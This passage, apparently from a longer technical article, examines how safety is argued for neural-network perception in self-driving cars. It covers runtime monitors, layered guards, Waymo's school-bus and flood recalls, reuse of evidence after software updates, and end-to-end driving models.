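Here *d* is the distance between the photograph's conditions and the cluster's typical example, and σ is the spread of the cluster. A photograph that matches the example exactly has a membership of 1, and one at a distance of σ has a membership of 0.5.

Eight of the ten rules predicted reliable detection, and two predicted unreliable detection. One of those two covered very dark views of city streets on clear nights, as drivers would expect. The other covered some views of city streets on overcast days, even though the monitor rated the detector reliable on overcast streets at dawn or dusk, when people would expect to see less. An engineer can use this second rule to avoid those conditions without knowing why detection is unreliable in them.

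Salvi and colleagues used the rules to write an operational design domain with the two unreliable clusters as exceptions. They then tested the monitor on new photographs from that domain, alongside other monitors trained on the same data. The table covers hazardous misses, where the detector failed to detect a stopped car ahead. All figures are shares of the images tested.

| Monitor | Hazardous misses flagged | Hazardous misses not flagged | False alarms |
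|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy rules | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

According to the abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than its rivals did, but it flagged none of the hazardous misses. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have done just as well on the first two measures and better on the third. The fuzzy monitor's real advantage is that it rarely interrupts the car. About 41% of the images had missed objects, hazardous or not. The monitor flagged only about 4% of these errors, though 55% of its alarms were right.

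The test included only about a dozen hazardous misses, so the monitor might catch some in a larger test. The first two columns together cover all the hazardous misses, so they should add up to the same total for every monitor. The totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, so the monitors may not have been tested on exactly the same images.

Salvi and colleagues also built a safety case on the stopped-car template, using a calculated miss rate of 23% in the permitted conditions. If the car meets a stopped vehicle every 500 metres and every miss counts as a crash, the upper limit is one crash every 2.2 km. This limit is far too pessimistic because it counts a single missed frame as a crash, while the original example required at least 14 missed frames. The calculation links the rules to a risk for the vehicle, but it isn't evidence that this detector is safe.

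The monitor has its own weak points after release. Human annotators supplied the dataset's weather and scene labels, but a moving car would need software to supply them, and that software could be wrong too. Salvi and colleagues also assume that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its operational design domain. One practical advantage of their rules is that developers can update them one example at a time after retraining the detector.

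### A fast classifier with a slower check

Even a perfect monitor only detects a problem, and the car still has to respond. In *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, Salay and Czarnecki (2022) propose a two-speed classifier modelled on psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate reasoning.

In one design, software first removes the effects of viewpoint and lighting from the image of an object. A neural network then compares the object with typical examples and quickly gives an answer and a confidence level. If confidence is low and there is time, a reasoning program takes over. It evaluates alternative answers and runs yes/no checks on the image, such as whether the object has wheels or carries a rider.

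Salay and Czarnecki argue that a network trained only on images can never classify road users perfectly, because people define a cyclist by what the person is doing. Flowers tied to a bicycle frame might confuse a fast classifier that has learned how bicycles usually look. A reasoning program could identify the flowers and conclude that they make no difference. Reviewers could also inspect the program's knowledge, which would be closer to a written specification.

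When an object appears suddenly, there is no time for reasoning, so the fast classifier should pass on its uncertainty. Suppose someone is walking a bicycle and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.55 for cyclist, 0.40 for pedestrian and 0.05 for car. The most likely category is wrong. Salay and Czarnecki propose that the classifier report a "credible set", the smallest group of categories whose probabilities add up to a chosen level. At 95%, the set is cyclist and pedestrian, and the planner must choose an action that is safe for both. The same approach might have helped in Tempe, where the software gave a woman pushing a bicycle a single label at a time and kept changing it.

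The 95% figure holds only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, and a developer who checked them on last year's roads cannot assume that they still are. 95% is also low for safety. At 99.9%, the set in this example would have to include "car", and if the set contains enough categories, there may be no action that is safe for all of them. The design also works only on objects that an earlier stage has detected, so it cannot recover a pedestrian whom the detector missed. Salay and Czarnecki did not build or test the system, and they leave open how the fast part should recognise things unlike anything in its training data.

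### Guarding the car without trusting the classifier

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to depend on learned software as little as possible. Traditional safety engineering requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components, which they consider infeasible for neural networks. They therefore want simpler "guards" around the learned parts, ideally conventional software that engineers can verify in the usual way.

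This works well for a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a block of airspace, because an ordinary navigation system can check its position and an ordinary guidance system can override the learned controller. A guard for a car needs the positions of other road users. If it gets them from the same perception system as the planner, a pedestrian that the system fails to detect will be missing from both.

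One alternative is a simple emergency braking system with its own conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that braking does not deal with every hazard and that frequent hard stops would be unacceptable. A guard with learned perception could react earlier and more smoothly, but it would need the same kind of evidence as the classifier it guards.

Developers could also build two different perception systems and hope they fail on different occasions. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both fail, because some scenes are hard for any system and it isn't feasible to test whether the failures are independent.

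They suggest combining these measures in layers, as nuclear power stations do. A reactor has a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps it within safe bounds, and a separate, thoroughly verified shutdown system. In a car, a learned driving system and a different learned safety system would handle most situations, with conventional emergency braking as a rarely used last resort. Developers can also make the task easier, for instance by running a driverless shuttle on its own track.

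The approach is convincing for collisions, where a guard only has to detect that something solid is in the way. But some traffic rules depend on what the object is. A collision guard would let a car drive past a stopped school bus, because the road beside the bus is clear until a child steps out.

### The cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street while children were getting off. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, past the stop arm. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

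Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a part of the software other than the classifier. The affected cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, but they were also designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

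On this account, the car labeled the bus as a person would have, but then handled it badly. Repeating the classifier's tests after the August release would probably have revealed no problem. The developer would have needed to test the whole system on stopped buses and continue each test until the bus folded in its stop arm.

Waymo changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. It installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, "following successful validation". The recall report does not specify which scenes Waymo used for validation, how many it used or what counted as a pass. A week before Waymo filed that report, NHTSA had asked for all related tests and their metrics in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked how Waymo's software detects and classifies stopped school buses, and how often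 each car had encountered one.

Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed the fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

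### When the person gets it wrong

One of the Austin incidents had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about the morning of 12 January. A Waymo car coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then contacted a remote assistant, a person who can advise it from elsewhere, to check whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

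The car stopped and got a second opinion when it was uncertain, which is roughly what a runtime monitor is meant to make it do. The remote agent made the perception error in the final decision. If a safety case relies on remote staff to resolve doubtful cases, it therefore needs evidence about how often they are wrong, what they can see on their screens and how long they have to answer. The five other vehicles also show the risk of using ordinary drivers as the benchmark. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but a high human rate would not make the behaviour acceptable for a competent and careful driver.

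The classifier may also have needed work on recognizing the bus's signals. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson says the company met with the district about jointly collecting data on different light patterns and conditions. This suggests that Waymo wanted more varied examples of the lights, though it does not establish that the classifier had misread any.

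In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

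These facts show that the November update did not end the violations, but not whether it made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since, so more incidents could have happened after the fix even at a much lower rate. Comparing the rates requires the number of school buses the cars encountered in each period, which NHTSA has requested.

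### Slowing down for a flood

A second Waymo recall also concerns a danger the software detected. On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed, but still drove in. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

The same day, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive, to make them less likely to reach a flooded, faster road. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. The restrictions make sense as an emergency measure because they do not require new evidence that the car can judge water depth. But they require the company to predict where floods will occur, and they do not change how the car responds to a flood somewhere unexpected.

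A permanent software fix needs stronger evidence. For its construction-zone recall in June, Waymo started installing new software on the 16th and began returning cars to freeways on the 25th. Nine days might be long enough to rerun a large set of simulations, but it is too short to learn from ordinary driving how the cars handle the different ways road crews close a lane.

### What an update does to old evidence

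After an update, a cautious developer could discard the evidence from all earlier driving and start counting miles again. Waymo released the faulty school-bus software on 20 August 2025 and the corrected version on 5 November, 11 weeks later. A fleet driving two million miles a week would cover 22 million miles in that time. If a given type of failure never occurred in those miles, the rule of three would show only that it happens less than about once in seven million miles. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate for American drivers at slightly more than one per 100 million miles. To show from driving alone that it had a lower rate, this fleet would need almost three years without a fatal crash or a software update.

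Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to build up confidence gradually. With no other information, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n* without one. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, the same record can justify expecting about 10*n* more failure-free hours. A developer could then release a few vehicles with enough evidence for their first year, and use that year's experience to justify the next. But the initial 95% confidence depends on engineers understanding the system as they would a traditional one, and they lack that understanding of neural networks. After each update, it is also unclear how much of the first year's experience still counts as evidence.

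Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, offer a middle way between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. In their example, a car with unchanged software has driven through a winter and now faces a summer in the same city. An assessor starts with three beliefs:

- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 winter scenarios.
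- There is also an 80% chance that it fails in at most one in 10,000 summer scenarios.
- There is a 90% chance that its failure rate in summer is no higher than in winter.

Many more detailed sets of beliefs are consistent with these three. The method looks for the least favourable one and reports the confidence that would remain:

*C* = minimum of Pr(*x* ≤ 0.001, given *n*₁ winter and *n*₂ summer scenarios without a failure)

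where *x* is the chance of failure per summer scenario. With 200 summer scenarios and no winter ones, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The benefit levels off, because no amount of winter driving can remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

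The exact percentages need checking, however. Suppose the assessor puts 80% of the weight on a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 in summer and 20% on a rate just above one in 1,000. This is compatible with all three beliefs. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the confidence is

0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.827

which is lower than the supposed minimum of 84.4%. The general idea does not depend on these figures, but a developer should recalculate them before using the method in a safety case.

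The 90% is also a matter of judgement. In the example, it rests on an analysis in which adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. People decide which scenarios count as adverse, and the conditions that are hard for them may differ from those that are hard for a detector. The fuzzy monitor, for instance, rated some overcast days worse than dusk.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Applying their reasoning to a retrained classifier would require confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a better average is weak evidence of that. Suppose the old version missed 100 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 80. If all 80 are among the original 100, the update has only removed errors. But if the old version detected 50 of those 80, the update has introduced 50 new errors, and the people it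 now misses might all be wheelchair users. Developers should therefore compare the two versions on each pedestrian as well as in total.

Even this comparison covers only the recordings the developer has and only the classifier, whereas the school-bus fault came from a change to prediction. A safety case could deal with this by recording which evidence depends on which parts of the software. After the August release, the developer could have used that record to find every test in which the car had to predict what a bus would do.

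### When there is no separate classifier

An end-to-end driving model is a network, or a set of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into a planned path. It may never label anything a pedestrian, so there may be no label to compare with the one a person would give.

A developer can still compare the path with what a competent and careful driver would do, as the road regulations already do for whole vehicles. This comparison is less exact than checking a label, because several paths may be equally good and the model can choose a safe path for a bad reason. For example, a model that stops for a school bus only because the cars ahead have stopped will look competent until it is first in the queue and fails to stop.

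To get more evidence, developers can train the driving model to also output a list of objects. They can score the list against reference labels and test it in fog or frost, as they would any other detector. The diagnosis in Ward and Habli's eye-disease system depended on the map of tissues, but the path a driving model plans might not depend on the list of objects, because the planning part of the model might never use it.

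Suppose such a model encounters 1,000 pedestrians, lists 980 of them and plans a safe path around 985. Even with scores this high, the list may be a poor guide to the path. If the model listed ten of the 15 pedestrians it endangered, checking the list for missing pedestrians would reveal only five of the 15 dangerous paths. The developer would have to test the connection between the list and the path directly, for example by editing a pedestrian out of a recording and checking whether both change. If only the list changes, it is poor evidence about why the car drives as it does.

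Written reasoning is easier for people to judge. Anyone who drives would see the fault behind Waymo's recall in a sentence such as "I am blocking the school bus, so I will move on." But the reasoning may leave out what changed the planned path. In the NVIDIA pilot, some disturbances to the images altered the path while the written reasons stayed the same. A reviewer can therefore treat a bad reason as a warning, but a good one doesn't prove that the model recognised the right things.

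The lack of intermediate outputs also makes incidents harder to investigate. NHTSA asked Waymo for synchronised views of each school-bus incident, showing the car's planned path and the predicted movements of other road users. Where those views did not explain the car's behaviour, it asked for further views of perception or planning. The developer of an end-to-end model could supply the planned path, but the predictions only if the model produced them. Even then, investigators would need to know whether the predictions had influenced the path.

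A developer could add a separate detector that checks the planned path and makes the car brake if something is in the way. This detector could be tested in ways that the driving model can't, and it might need only one category, "object". But to keep the car from passing a stopped school bus, it would have to recognise the bus and read its lights, so the developer would need a category list, reference labels and a limit on how often the detector may be wrong.
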